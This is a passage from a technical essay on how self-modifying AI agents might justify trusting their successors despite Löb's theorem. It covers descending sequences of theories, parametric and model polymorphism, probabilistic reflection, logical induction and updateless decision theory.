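The chain of ever weaker successors ended because its theories were numbered from the bottom, so one could try numbering them from the top. Let each theory Uₙ consist of PA and the soundness schema for the next theory, Uₙ₊₁. This schema contains every sentence of the form □ₙ₊₁P → P, where □ₙ₊₁P means that Uₙ₊₁ proves P. An agent that uses U₀ could then approve one that uses U₁, and so on without end.

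The definition looks circular, because each theory's axioms mention the next theory and there is no last one to start from. Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, writes up a proof by Will Sawin, with contributions from Fallenstein, that exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition like this. Circularity is therefore not the problem. But all the theories in the sequence are inconsistent, although none of them has an axiom about itself. To see why, let A be the sentence "every Uₙ is inconsistent", and reason in PA:

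1. Suppose PA proves A. Each Uₙ contains PA, so each Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
2. Each Uₙ also proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent, by the axiom with 0=1 in place of P.
3. So every Uₙ is inconsistent, which is what A states.
4. This proves □A → A in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves A.

PA is sound, so A is true. The argument needs PA to prove step 2 for all n at once, and a condition on the axioms can prevent that.

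### A condition about set theory

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff use the condition that n does not code a proof of 0=1 in ZFC. If ψ(n) stands for this condition, their version of Uₙ consists of PA and, for every formula φ(x), the axiom

ψ(n) → ∀x (□ₙ₊₁φ(x) → φ(x)).

If ZFC is consistent, PA can prove ψ(n) for any particular n by decoding n and checking it. Uₙ therefore still proves the soundness schema for Uₙ₊₁, and an agent that uses Uₙ can approve a successor that uses Uₙ₊₁. But PA cannot prove ∀n ψ(n), which is Con(ZFC). If it could, ZFC would also prove Con(ZFC), because ZFC proves everything that PA proves, and Gödel's second theorem rules this out if ZFC is consistent. PA can therefore no longer carry out step 2 for all n.

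PA cannot rule out non-standard models in which Con(ZFC) is false. In such a model, some non-standard element codes a "proof" of 0=1 in ZFC. Let a be the least such element. In this model ψ(a) is false, so the extra axioms of the theory with index a have no effect, and that theory amounts to PA. The theory with index a−1 adds the soundness of PA, the one with index a−2 adds the soundness of that theory, and so on up to U₀. The model therefore contains an ordinary chain of ever weaker theories, except that its length is the non-standard number a. Each handover lowers the number of remaining links by one. After any standard number of handovers, the number remaining is still non-standard, so the actual agents never reach the end.

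The condition has to concern a theory whose consistency PA cannot derive from PA's own consistency. If ψ(n) were about proofs in PA instead, PA would prove, by Weaver's case split, that every ψ(n) is provable. Step 2 would then work again, and the theories would be inconsistent.

The condition about ZFC keeps the theories consistent if ZFC is, but they are not sound, because every Uₙ proves that ZFC is inconsistent. To see this, suppose Con(ZFC) is added to every Uₙ as an axiom. All the conditions ψ(n) then hold, and each enlarged theory proves the next one consistent. If the next one were inconsistent, Uₙ₊₁ would refute Con(ZFC), and by the soundness schema Con(ZFC) would be false, contradicting the added axiom. PA can verify this for all n, so by the argument above all the enlarged theories are inconsistent. Each Uₙ must therefore refute Con(ZFC) without the added axiom.

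An agent that uses one of these theories also falls into the procrastination paradox, because it can trust its successor's proof that somebody will press the button later. In every model of its theory, somebody presses the button, but only at a non-standard time, which is later than any time that actually comes.

### Sound theories that prove less

At a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Paul Christiano and Fallenstein removed the false theorems by having each theory claim only that the next is consistent. Their theory Vₙ, described by Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, consists of PA and a single axiom:

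ψ(n) → Con(Vₙ₊₁).

As before, PA can check ψ(n) for each n, so each Vₙ proves Con(Vₙ₊₁). The proof that V₀ is consistent relies on Gödel's second theorem for ZFC.

1. Reason in ZFC, and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Then there is a least n for which ψ(n) is false.
2. PA can verify that ψ(n) is false, so the extra axiom of Vₙ adds nothing, and Vₙ proves exactly what PA proves.
3. For smaller numbers ψ is true, so Vₙ₋₁ is equivalent to PA + Con(PA), Vₙ₋₂ to PA plus the consistency of that theory, and so on up to V₀. ZFC proves that all theories built in this way are consistent.
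4. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, V₀ is consistent. Equivalently, it proves that if V₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.
5. Now suppose that V₀ really is inconsistent. ZFC can check the contradiction, so by step 4 it proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem ZFC is inconsistent.

Hence V₀ is consistent if ZFC is. The later theories are consistent too, because if Vₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Vₙ would prove both Con(Vₙ₊₁) and its negation. The extra axiom of each Vₙ is therefore true, so every theory in the sequence is sound.

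This approach requires goals that can be stated as universal claims with checkable instances. PA can prove that a consistent theory containing PA proves no false claim of this form, so Vₙ can prove that whatever Vₙ₊₁ proves of this form is true. Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world", assuming that a bounded computation can settle whether the world has survived until time t. The machine's goal of never opening the valve under pressure is also suitable. Eventually finishing the cooling routine and pressing the button at some point are not suitable goals, so an agent that uses Vₙ cannot justify waiting by the reasoning of the procrastination paradox.

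Each successor still loses some mathematics, since Vₙ proves Con(Vₙ₊₁) and Vₙ₊₁ does not. To show that the loss is limited, Fallenstein uses the proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength. This ordinal never increases along the sequence and cannot decrease infinitely often, so from some point on all the theories have the same one. Fallenstein conjectures that every theory in the sequence has the ordinal of PA but had not had time to check. In the earlier finite chain, by contrast, the successor that steps down from PA with its soundness schema to PA can no longer prove the theorem about hydras.

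ZFC is a rather arbitrary ingredient in a theory of arithmetic, and Fallenstein shows how to do without it by letting ψ(n) state that n does not code a proof of 0=1 in V₀ itself. The theories are then consistent if PA, PA + Con(PA), and the further theories obtained by repeatedly adding consistency sentences are all consistent. This is a much weaker assumption than the consistency of ZFC.

The theories Uₙ prove each other's soundness but are not sound, while the theories Vₙ are sound but prove only each other's consistency. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) starts from a theorem about 2-consistency. A theory is 2-consistent if it proves no false sentence of the form "there is an x such that for every y, x and y have a certain checkable relation". The theorem applies to sufficiently strong, 2-consistent theories whose axioms a program can list. No program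 can list an endless sequence of such theories in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next. A sound theory is 2-consistent, and the soundness schema for a theory, in the form Yudkowsky and Herreshoff use, implies that theory's 2-consistency. So no program could generate an endless sequence of sound theories that each prove the next one sound. Łełyk and Walsh study whether more complicated sequences, which no program can list, escape the theorem, but an agent has to be able to write down its successor's axioms.

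### Parametric polymorphism

In the second construction, all the agents use the same theory. A single proof has to work for any value of a number κ, much as a polymorphic function in programming works for inputs of any type. Fallenstein first applied the method to a toy game in *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*. The first proof had an error, and a new one replaced it.

Add a constant κ to the language of PA. The theory PA(κ) consists of PA, with induction for the larger language, and for every formula φ(κ) the axiom

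κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ−1)),

where □ means provability in PA(κ) itself. So if κ is positive and PA(κ) proves something about κ, the same thing holds of κ−1.

All the axioms of PA(κ) are true in the standard model whatever ordinary number κ names, even though the theory looks dangerously close to one that proves its own soundness. If κ is 0, the new axioms are true because their condition fails. Suppose all the axioms are true when κ is n. Then everything PA(κ) proves is also true when κ is n. If κ is n+1, φ(κ−1) is φ(n), which is therefore true whenever φ(κ) is provable, so the axioms hold for n+1 as well. By induction they hold for every ordinary number, so PA(κ) is consistent.

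PA(κ) cannot prove κ > 0, since its axioms are true when κ is 0. Designers can't safely add κ > 0 as an axiom either, because the case where φ is 0=1 would then let the theory prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent.

Suppose that each agent is a program that runs for one step and then either shuts down or hands over to another program. It may hand over to a program p only if it has a proof in PA(κ) of Safe(p, κ), the claim that nothing goes wrong in the κ steps from when p starts, whichever programs run during those steps. Program A must decide whether to hand over to B, which follows the same rule. The following argument lets A prove Safe(B, κ) without identifying the program C that will come after B.

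1. If κ is 0, Safe(B, κ) covers no steps and is true.
2. If κ is positive, A reads B's code and verifies that B's own step is safe.
3. After that step B shuts down, which is safe, or hands over to some C for which it has proved Safe(C, κ). In the second case A can conclude □Safe(C, κ).
4. By the axiom, Safe(C, κ−1) holds.
5. B's one safe step and the κ−1 safe steps after it make κ, so Safe(B, κ) holds.

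At the second handover, B considers C, which will choose its own successor D by the same rule. B has to prove Safe(C, κ), not just Safe(C, κ−1), and it can do so by the same five steps, with C in place of B and D in place of C. A's guarantee covers κ steps from B's start, κ−1 from C's and κ−2 from D's, but B's guarantee for C covers κ steps again. The number decreases only within a program's reasoning about later programs, and no program has a weaker theory than its parent.

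This is why the proof has to hold for a general κ. If B were proved safe for only the next hundred steps, its successor would be covered for only 99, and the line of successors would eventually end. The designers know that the theorems of PA(κ) are true for every ordinary value of κ, so they can conclude that B and its successors are safe for any number of steps. The case κ = 0 also prevents endless delay, because the axiom then gives no information about what the successor has proved. An agent therefore cannot show that waiting will get the button pressed, so it presses the button itself.

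However, the agents cannot draw the designers' conclusion. A cannot prove that κ is not 0, and if κ is 0, Safe(B, κ) guarantees nothing. A hands over to B because its rule permits it, just as Weaver's machine acts on what is assertible without being able to prove it true. It is also unclear what believing the axioms would mean for the agent, since κ is not the number of anything in its world. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff present neither this theory nor their descending sequence as a realistic set of beliefs for an agent. Each shows only that Löb's theorem does not rule out endless approval.

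A 2014 proposal listed on LessWrong was meant to let an agent prove that its line of successors never ends, by using transfinite ordinals in place of ordinary numbers. Its author later found that this version was wrong.

### Model polymorphism

The constant κ would be less mysterious if it counted something mathematicians already study. In the version that Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, a number t counts large sets. They took this idea, called model polymorphism, from the report on self-improving agents that MIRI announced earlier that year.

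HOL is higher-order logic, in which variables can range over functions and sets as well as individual objects. Fallenstein and Kumar worked in HOL4, a proof assistant for this logic, and used a description of HOL that Kumar and others had formalised within HOL. They call the described logic inner HOL and the logic used to describe it outer HOL. They combine three parts to prove in outer HOL that a sentence P holds if inner HOL proves it.

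1. They assume a strongly inaccessible cardinal, and use it to build a model of inner HOL. Such a cardinal is uncountable, larger than the set of all subsets of anything smaller than itself, and not the union of fewer than that many smaller sets.
2. A soundness theorem from earlier work shows that whatever inner HOL proves is true in all its models, and so in this one.
3. For each P, a program produces a "certificate theorem", which connects the truth of the inner copy of P in this model to the truth of P outside. The model's numbers correspond one to one to the numbers of outer HOL, so the inner copy cannot be about extra, non-standard ones.

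This works only once, because the inner proof may use only the usual axioms of HOL, so a successor that relied on it could not assume the inaccessible cardinal when approving its own successor. If the inner proof may assume n such cardinals, each larger than the last, the outer proof has to assume n+1. Gödel's theorem makes some gap of this kind unavoidable.

Fallenstein and Kumar therefore leave the number of cardinals general. Let L(0) state that a certain universe of objects is at least as large as HOL's basic infinite type. Let L(t+1) state that the universe is strongly inaccessible and has a strictly smaller subset of which L(t) is true. They show that for every program p, if inner HOL proves

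∀t (L(t) → Safe(p, t)),

then outer HOL can conclude

∀t (L(t+1) → Safe(p, t)).

For each t, the assumption L(t+1) provides a model of inner HOL in which L(t) is true. If the first formula is provable, it is true in that model, so the inner copy of Safe(p, t) is true there, and Safe(p, t) follows outside. The models may differ with t, which is roughly where the name comes from. An agent needs to claim only that its successor's theorems are true in smaller models that its assumptions provide, not that they are true in the one universe in which it reasons.

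The example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with a new version. Here Safe(p, t) means that version p, and any updates it permits, behave safely for t updates. A version installs p only after a proof of the first formula. To show the initial version is safe for two updates, one assumes L(2) and concludes that any version it installs is safe for one update. That version's proof needs only L(1) to cover that update. Each update uses up one large cardinal in the argument about the initial version, but each new version has to prove its claim for all t, so the requirement does not weaken from one version to the next.

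The designers must still assume that L(t) holds for every t. This assumption is true in a suitable model if there is a Mahlo cardinal, which is an inaccessible cardinal with, among other properties, as many inaccessible cardinals below it as it has members. Fallenstein and Kumar call the existence of a Mahlo cardinal a much stronger assumption than they need, though set theorists commonly use it. The construction avoids the obscure meaning of κ but requires a commitment about very large sets, and someone who doubts such sets would have to accept that commitment before relying on an update to a file system.

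The certificate theorems and both reflection principles exist as working code, with about 1,800 lines for the automation and another 1,000 or so of supporting proofs. Fallenstein and Kumar left the self-modifying operating system for future work, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced toy models of agents in HOL as the next step. According to MIRI, the implementation ran into difficulties that the theory had not revealed, mostly because of HOL's type variables, which stand for unspecified types. One restriction in the paper involves the type variable that serves as the universe of sets. If the sentence P mentions it, the program produces the impossible requirement that this type be smaller than itself.

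### Systems that check proofs before they change

A simpler design would avoid most of this apparatus. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that the operating system could forbid any update that changes the replacement mechanism, including its proof checker. The designers would then need to verify the checker and show that its logic proves only true statements just once. Conditional trust is necessary only if later versions may change the mechanism.

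The proof checker Milawa already allows this in a limited form. It accepts a new version of itself when given a proof that the new version can prove only what the old one could. Anyone who trusted the old version can therefore trust the new one, with no assumption about large cardinals. But the new version can only find proofs faster or in a more convenient form, and its logic can never become stronger. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest asking instead for a proof that whatever the new version accepts is true, which would allow a stronger logic but require stronger assumptions.

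All these designs assume a system that requires a proof before it changes. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat the Gödel machine as the theoretical upper limit of self-improvement. The agents they survey instead use examples, feedback and experience to update a language model's parameters or the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around it. Conditional trust plays no part in these updates unless someone adds a proof requirement.

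In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that programs able to inspect and modify themselves should have to attach a proof to each modification. She considers this more practical now because verification tools and language models have improved. When the property and the checker are both fixed, her proposal matches the simpler design of the operating system. An agent that may also replace its checker with one for a stronger logic needs something like the conditions on κ or t, and its builders must accept assumptions that the agent cannot prove.

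## The view that self-trust is a matter of probability

The agents that use κ or t act only on proofs. People usually trust their own reasoning without proof or certainty that it is reliable. By Löb's theorem, an agent that is certain of its own correctness ends up believing everything. In *Trusting Yourself (Formally)*, Christiano asks how much confidence in itself a consistent reasoner can have, and whether an agent that is 99% confident does any better than one that is certain.

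### Whether to keep a deduction engine

Christiano imagines an AI in an environment that it can describe completely in mathematical terms. A deduction engine proves statements about this environment, and the AI bases its decisions on them. The AI could save energy by replacing the engine with a program that declares statements true or false pseudo-randomly, so it needs a reason to keep the engine.

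In the discussion under the post, Christiano reduces this to a choice between two boxes. The engine reports that opening box B is fatal and that box A contains a nickel, so the AI opens A. Suppose the AI had first asked whether to use the engine for such choices or guess. The engine is useful here if A is the better box whenever the engine concludes that it is. This condition is an instance of the soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, an engine that proved the condition would also prove that A is the better box, whatever the boxes contained.

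A commenter objected that the AI does not need this statement, because it can deduce that guessing leads to poor results and so keep the engine. But the AI also has to evaluate keeping the engine, which requires assuming that the engine's future conclusions will be true. The engine can at least prove that the pseudo-random program endorses falsehoods, which a sound engine cannot prove about itself. This gives the AI a reason to distrust the random program, but no reason to rely on the engine.

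Christiano suggested asking for calibration instead. For a sentence A, a probability p and a time T, let S₁ be the statement "at time T, the AI gives A probability p", and let S₂ be "S₁ is true, and so is A". The AI believes itself perfectly calibrated if the probability it gives S₂ is always exactly p times the probability it gives S₁. When p = 1, the AI is certain that anything it is certain of at time T is true, and Christiano expected Löb's argument to apply again. He therefore asked whether the AI could consistently believe a weaker claim, which replaces the exact factor p with any factor between p − 0.01 and p + 0.01.

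The weaker claim looks promising because Löb's argument relies on the derivability conditions, and one of them, D2, fails if □P means "the AI gives P a probability above 0.99". If the AI gives both P and P → Q a probability of 0.992, the laws of probability guarantee only 0.984 for Q. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong did not show that a probabilistic agent can approve its successors.

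### A probability assignment that describes itself

In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász wrote *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) described their result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth. They replace truth with probability. To the language of a base theory T they add a symbol for the probabilities of the sentences in the enlarged language. Let Pr(φ) be the probability that an assignment actually gives to φ, and let Pr(⌜φ⌝) be the expression inside the language that is meant to refer to this number. Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* states the reflection principle, which covers every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

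if a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr(a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

So if φ has a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, the assignment gives probability 1 to the statement that it does. A converse follows by contraposition. If the assignment gives any positive probability to a ≤ Pr(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b, then Pr(φ) really lies between a and b, inclusive.

The principle uses strict inequalities because of sentences like the liar. Let H be a sentence equivalent to Pr(⌜H⌝) < 0.3. If H had a probability below 0.3, the assignment would give probability 1 to that fact, and therefore to H. If H had a probability above 0.3, the assignment would give H probability 0. So H's probability must be exactly 0.3. If the assignment had to give probability 1 to the value being exactly 0.3, it would again give H probability 0. But the principle requires only that it give probability 1 to the value lying between 0.29 and 0.31, between 0.299 and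 0.301, and so on. The assignment can therefore give probability 0.3 to the value being very slightly below 0.3, and 0.7 to its not being below.

The proof that a suitable assignment exists uses a fixed-point theorem. An assignment is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability, which makes it equivalent to a probability distribution over the complete, consistent theories in the language.

1. For a coherent assignment A, let R(A) be the set of coherent assignments that are certain of T and of every statement a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b that is correct for A. The aim is to find an A that belongs to R(A).
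2. R(A) is never empty. Take a model of T and let the new symbol refer to A. All the required statements are true in this structure, so R(A) contains the assignment that gives 1 to every sentence true in it and 0 to the rest.
3. Any mixture of two members of R(A) is also in R(A), because a sentence that has probability 1 in both also has it in the mixture.
4. If a < A(φ) < b, the same holds for every assignment close enough to A. So if assignments A₁, A₂, … approach A, and members of R(A₁), R(A₂), … approach B, then B belongs to R(A).
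5. By an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, these conditions guarantee an A that belongs to R(A), because the space of coherent assignments is compact and convex.

Step 4 would fail with ≤ in place of <, because a ≤ A(φ) can hold in the limit without holding for any of the assignments that approach it. The group reported trying closed intervals without success. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* avoids the paradoxes differently, by giving some sentences a range of values instead of a single value. This range may be the whole interval from 0 to 1.

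### Infinitesimal errors

The probability assignment's description of itself is slightly wrong, and only non-standard models can accommodate the error. Christiano confirmed an argument for this from the discussion of Yudkowsky's post. The argument uses a sentence G equivalent to Pr(⌜G⌝) = 0.

1. If Pr(G) were positive, it would be greater than 1/n for some ordinary number n. The assignment would be certain of this, and so certain that G is false, which is a contradiction. Hence Pr(G) = 0.
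2. By reflection, the assignment is certain that Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1/n for every ordinary n.
3. It is also certain that G is false, and therefore that Pr(⌜G⌝) is not 0.

So according to the assignment, Pr(⌜G⌝) is positive but smaller than every fraction 1/n, and its reciprocal is larger than every ordinary number. All the probability therefore goes to theories that only non-standard models satisfy. These theories can still be correct about arithmetic. The proof works even if T contains every true sentence of arithmetic, including Con(PA), and the assignment is then certain of all of them. The non-standard numbers allow the assignment to differ from its description of itself.

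This gap also blocks Löb's argument when □P means "P has probability 1". Let K be equivalent to Pr(⌜K⌝) < 1. If K had a probability below 1, the assignment would give probability 1 to that fact, and so to K. Therefore Pr(K) = 1. But then the assignment also gives probability 1 to the statement that K has a probability below 1, so D1 fails.

If the assignment accepted the reflection principle as a single general statement, the same reasoning could be carried out within it to conclude that K is false. Christiano points out that the general statement therefore has probability 0, although it is true and each of its instances has probability 1. Similarly, PA proves each of C(0), C(1), C(2), … but not Con(PA). The case of the reflection principle is more extreme, because PA does not refute Con(PA).

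The proof of this result is not constructive, and no program can compute such an assignment of probabilities. No program can even give every theorem of PA a probability above one half and every sentence that PA refutes a probability below one half. Yudkowsky wrote that the Löbian obstacle would remain until someone found a computable version and showed how a self-modifying agent would use it. Fallenstein and Soares observed that the procrastination paradox also affects this approach.

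### A market in sentences

A program can compute a sequence of probability assignments that improves over time. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats the probability of a sentence as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. On day n, the reasoner publishes a price for each sentence, while a slow deductive process lists theorems, for example all theorems of PA with proofs of at most n characters.

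A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy and sell, given the prices so far. It must compute its strategy in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes on day n is at most a constant times some fixed power of n. A trader's holdings on day n have one value for each assignment of truth values that respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems listed so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no trader exploits it.

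For example, if the price of 1+1=2 stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader that bought one share a day would risk a limited sum until the proof appeared, and would gain 50 cents every day after that. A trader can also profit from sentences that are never settled. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, and their prices are 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 and are worth at least $10 once a proof of the disjunction appears.

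Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor by combining all polynomial-time traders, each with a limited budget, into a single trader. Every day the algorithm finds prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because the traders' orders must depend continuously on the prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. Continuity has the same role here as the strict inequalities in the reflection principle. The day-n price of the sentence "on day n, my price is below 80 cents" approaches 80 cents as n grows, and no polynomial-time trader can reliably predict which side of 80 cents it will fall on.

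### What the market concludes about consistency

The price of every sentence converges, and the limiting prices are coherent, meaning that they form a probability distribution over the complete theories that extend the axioms. The price of each theorem approaches 1. More usefully, if a polynomial-time program generates a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proofs are far too long to have appeared by then. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them.

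This lets the machine M rely on its assistant without needing □P → P. If the assistant reports only theorems, and the reports form a series of this kind, M can learn to believe each new report before it has a proof.

The same result applies to consistency. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows, and let the nth sentence be "no proof in PA with at most f(n) symbols ends in a contradiction". If PA is consistent, it proves each of these sentences, so the probability the inductor assigns to the nth sentence on day n approaches 1 as n grows. Pudlák's result gives M a proof of such a sentence, but the proof grows with the bound. The inductor gives M a high probability without a proof, even when f(n) is too large for such a proof to be practical.

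An inductor over PA also comes to trust ZFC in this way, if ZFC is consistent. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that these two results are unimpressive alone, since a program that presumed every theory consistent until someone refuted it would do as well. Unlike that program, a logical inductor can learn to reject inconsistent theories before anyone finds a contradiction in them. When a polynomial-time program generates a sequence of inconsistent theories, the inductor learns to reject the nth one by day n, even if its shortest contradiction is very long.

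The limiting price of Con(PA) lies strictly between 0 and 1, because PA neither proves nor refutes it. By a theorem called non-dogmatism, the limiting price of a sentence is below 1 if the axioms do not prove it, and above 0 if they do not refute it. To show that the price of an unrefuted sentence φ stays above 0 in the limit, the proof uses a trader with $1. The trader buys a share of φ for at most 50 cents when the price first falls that low, another for at most 25 cents, another for at most 12.5 cents, and so on. If the price approached 0, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares. Because the axioms do not refute φ, there is always an admissible valuation in which each share is worth $1, so the trader would exploit the market.

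The remaining probability is on complete theories that contain PA and ¬Con(PA), which only non-standard models satisfy. For each ordinary number m, the sentence "there is no contradiction with at most m symbols" has a limiting price of 1, so all this probability is on contradictions whose length in symbols is greater than every ordinary number. It does not represent a suspicion that someone might one day find a contradiction in PA. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that deduction from PA never produces evidence against non-standard numbers.

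The remainder is only part of the probability that goes to such theories. The complete theory of the standard model has a limiting probability of 0. If that probability were positive, one could define arithmetical truth from the limiting prices, which a formula of arithmetic can describe, and Tarski's theorem rules this out. So with probability 1, a theory drawn from the limiting distribution contains a sentence that is false of the ordinary numbers, and the negation of Con(PA) may be one such sentence.

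One might still want a reasoner to approach certainty about a true universal statement as it verifies more and more instances. Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that no computable procedure can approximate beliefs that do this, are non-dogmatic, and meet a weak requirement of coherence. Designers who are sure that PA is consistent can condition the prices on Con(PA), which gives a logical inductor over PA + Con(PA). The new inductor's limiting price for Con(PA + Con(PA)) is then below 1.

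For the control program, a limit below 1 need not matter. Suppose the program never opens the valve under pressure but PA cannot prove this. The price of the claim that it never does so has a limit below 1, but the price on day n of "the valve opens under pressure within f(n) steps" approaches 0. For the cooling routine, if the nth starting state is easy to compute and the routine finishes from every starting state, the price on day n of "the routine finishes from state n" approaches 1.

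The designers still have to choose sound axioms, because all these theorems also hold for an inductor over PA + ¬Con(PA), and the probability it assigns to ¬Con(PA) approaches 1.

### Trust in later beliefs

The self-trust theorem compares the prices on day n with those on a later day f(n). Let φ be the nth sentence in a series that a polynomial-time program generates, and count φ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Let I be 0 if the later price of φ is at most p, and 1 if it exceeds p by a small margin, with a continuous rise in between. Write E for the inductor's expected value on day n. The theorem states that

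E(φ · I) ≥ p · E(I),

up to an error that vanishes as n grows. Roughly, if M supposes that it will later give φ a probability above 95%, it should already give φ at least 95% under that supposition, even if it now thinks φ unlikely.

This is close to what Christiano asked for, with "at least p" in place of a margin of one percentage point. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, write that logical inductors "place strong trust in their own reasoning process". The theorem has two restrictions. The first is that the function I must be continuous, because a sharp cutoff would cause trouble for sentences about M's own prices. Let φ be "my price on day f(n) will be below 0.5". On the supposition that the price will be 0.5 or more, φ is false, so M should give it a probability near 0, not 0.5. The second restriction comes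 from the error term. If M thinks its later price is very unlikely to exceed p, both sides of the inequality are close to 0, and the theorem implies almost nothing about what M should believe on the supposition that the price does exceed p.

A related theorem is that today's price approaches the price the inductor expects for a later day. In the long run, then, M will not expect its confidence in φ to rise without already having raised it. Both theorems apply to one program that keeps running, not to a successor with a different program or to a decision to rewrite the present one.

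### Agents that could rewrite their own decisions

Demski and colleagues study that decision for agents that maximise expected utility and follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before making its observations.

Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that considers only its situation after seeing heads will refuse. But before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, so the same agent would have wanted to rewrite itself into one that pays. An updateless agent already pays, so it has no reason to rewrite itself in this way.

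In the later version of the theory, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses its entire policy, its response to every possible observation, at once. Demski and colleagues assume that a policy's expected utility depends only on outward behaviour. For every policy that includes self-modification, there is one that behaves identically without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this unsatisfying because an agent that has already worked out all its future responses does not need to trust its later self.

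The earlier version, UDT 1.0, chooses each response separately and is uncertain about the others. This can lead to poor coordination. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, without remembering its first choice, and receives $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red too. To show that UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action, Demski and colleagues make five assumptions:

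- Each self-modification fixes the response to exactly one other observation, and that response is not a self-modification.
- Fixing a response is worth the same as performing an outwardly identical action while knowing that the agent would give that response anyway.
- The agent expects the response that belongs to the best combination of two responses, whichever it turns out to be, to be worth at least as much as the best combination it can calculate.
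- The agent is certain that its later self, choosing separately, will pick the response that belongs to the best combination.
- The agent knows that its later self follows UDT 1.0, though not what that self will choose.

The proof compares a self-modification with the best ordinary action. The second assumption implies that the self-modification is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary action now and some response later. The third implies that the agent can do as well as that combination by taking the best ordinary action and leaving the later response to whatever calculation identifies the best combination. The fourth and fifth imply that its later self will choose that response without being forced to. The agent therefore gains nothing by rewriting itself.

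Only the decision rule persists, and only in the sense that the agent never strictly prefers to change it. If changing the rule is exactly as good as keeping it, the theorem allows either. The agent judges a change by its own expectations, so an agent with false beliefs or harmful goals keeps its rule for the same reasons as a good one.

The third assumption largely serves the purpose that the soundness schema would serve for an agent that acts on proofs. Demski and colleagues consider it too strong, and compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing which move it is. They also note that the agent needs probabilities about its own probabilities, which the reflection principle allows but no program can compute.

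Logical induction is computable, but it does not yet supply what an updateless agent needs. Such an agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest prices can be almost anything. The agent also needs probabilities for its possible future states of belief, but a sentence that lists all the prices on a given day is far longer than any sentence the inductor has priced by then. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification that solves this second problem. Demski and colleagues conjecture that, with some further conditions, a version of UDT 1.0 would work for such a reasoner.

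### How errors add up

The theorems about logical inductors describe what happens as n grows without limit, and they imply nothing about any particular day. For example, changing all the prices on day 23 to 0 leaves the sequence a logical inductor. No program can compute, for every theorem and every level short of certainty, such as 99%, a day after which the theorem's price stays above that level. Such a program could be used to decide which sentences are theorems, which no program can do. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm's running time as "abysmal" and do not intend the algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, which no one can run but which has influenced practical methods.

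A more basic difficulty is that small errors accumulate. If each handover to a new version carries an independent 1% chance of a serious mistake, the chance that a hundred handovers all go well is about 37%. Each handover repeats the loss of probability that made D2 fail, so the feature of probability that defeats Löb's argument also weakens trust over a long series of successors.

It is not enough for the chance of error at each handover to approach 0. If the errors are independent and the chances are 1/100, 1/101, 1/102 and so on, the chance that no mistake has occurred falls to 1% after about 9,800 handovers, and keeps falling towards 0. To keep the total risk below 1% for ever, the chances have to shrink fast enough for their sum to stay below 1%, for example by starting below 0.5% and at least halving each time. The theorems on logical induction guarantee that errors vanish, but not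 that they vanish this fast. The arguments with κ and t cover any number of handovers at once if their assumptions are true.

The calculation changes if the errors have a common cause, a possibility that a commenter raised in reply to Christiano's original question. If every version uses the same axioms, a 1% doubt about those axioms stays at 1% however many versions follow, because an error in the axioms would affect them all. The self-trust theorem also avoids some of the accumulation of doubt, since it compares day n directly with day f(n), however far apart they are. But each rewrite of the program can introduce a new mistake, and those risks still add up.

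## The view that trust does not rest on a proof of one's own consistency

If every version of a self-modifying machine uses PA, any doubt about whether PA is consistent applies to them all. By Gödel's second theorem, PA cannot prove Con(PA) if it is consistent. A common response is that nothing of value was lost, because such a proof would not have reassured anyone who doubted PA's consistency.

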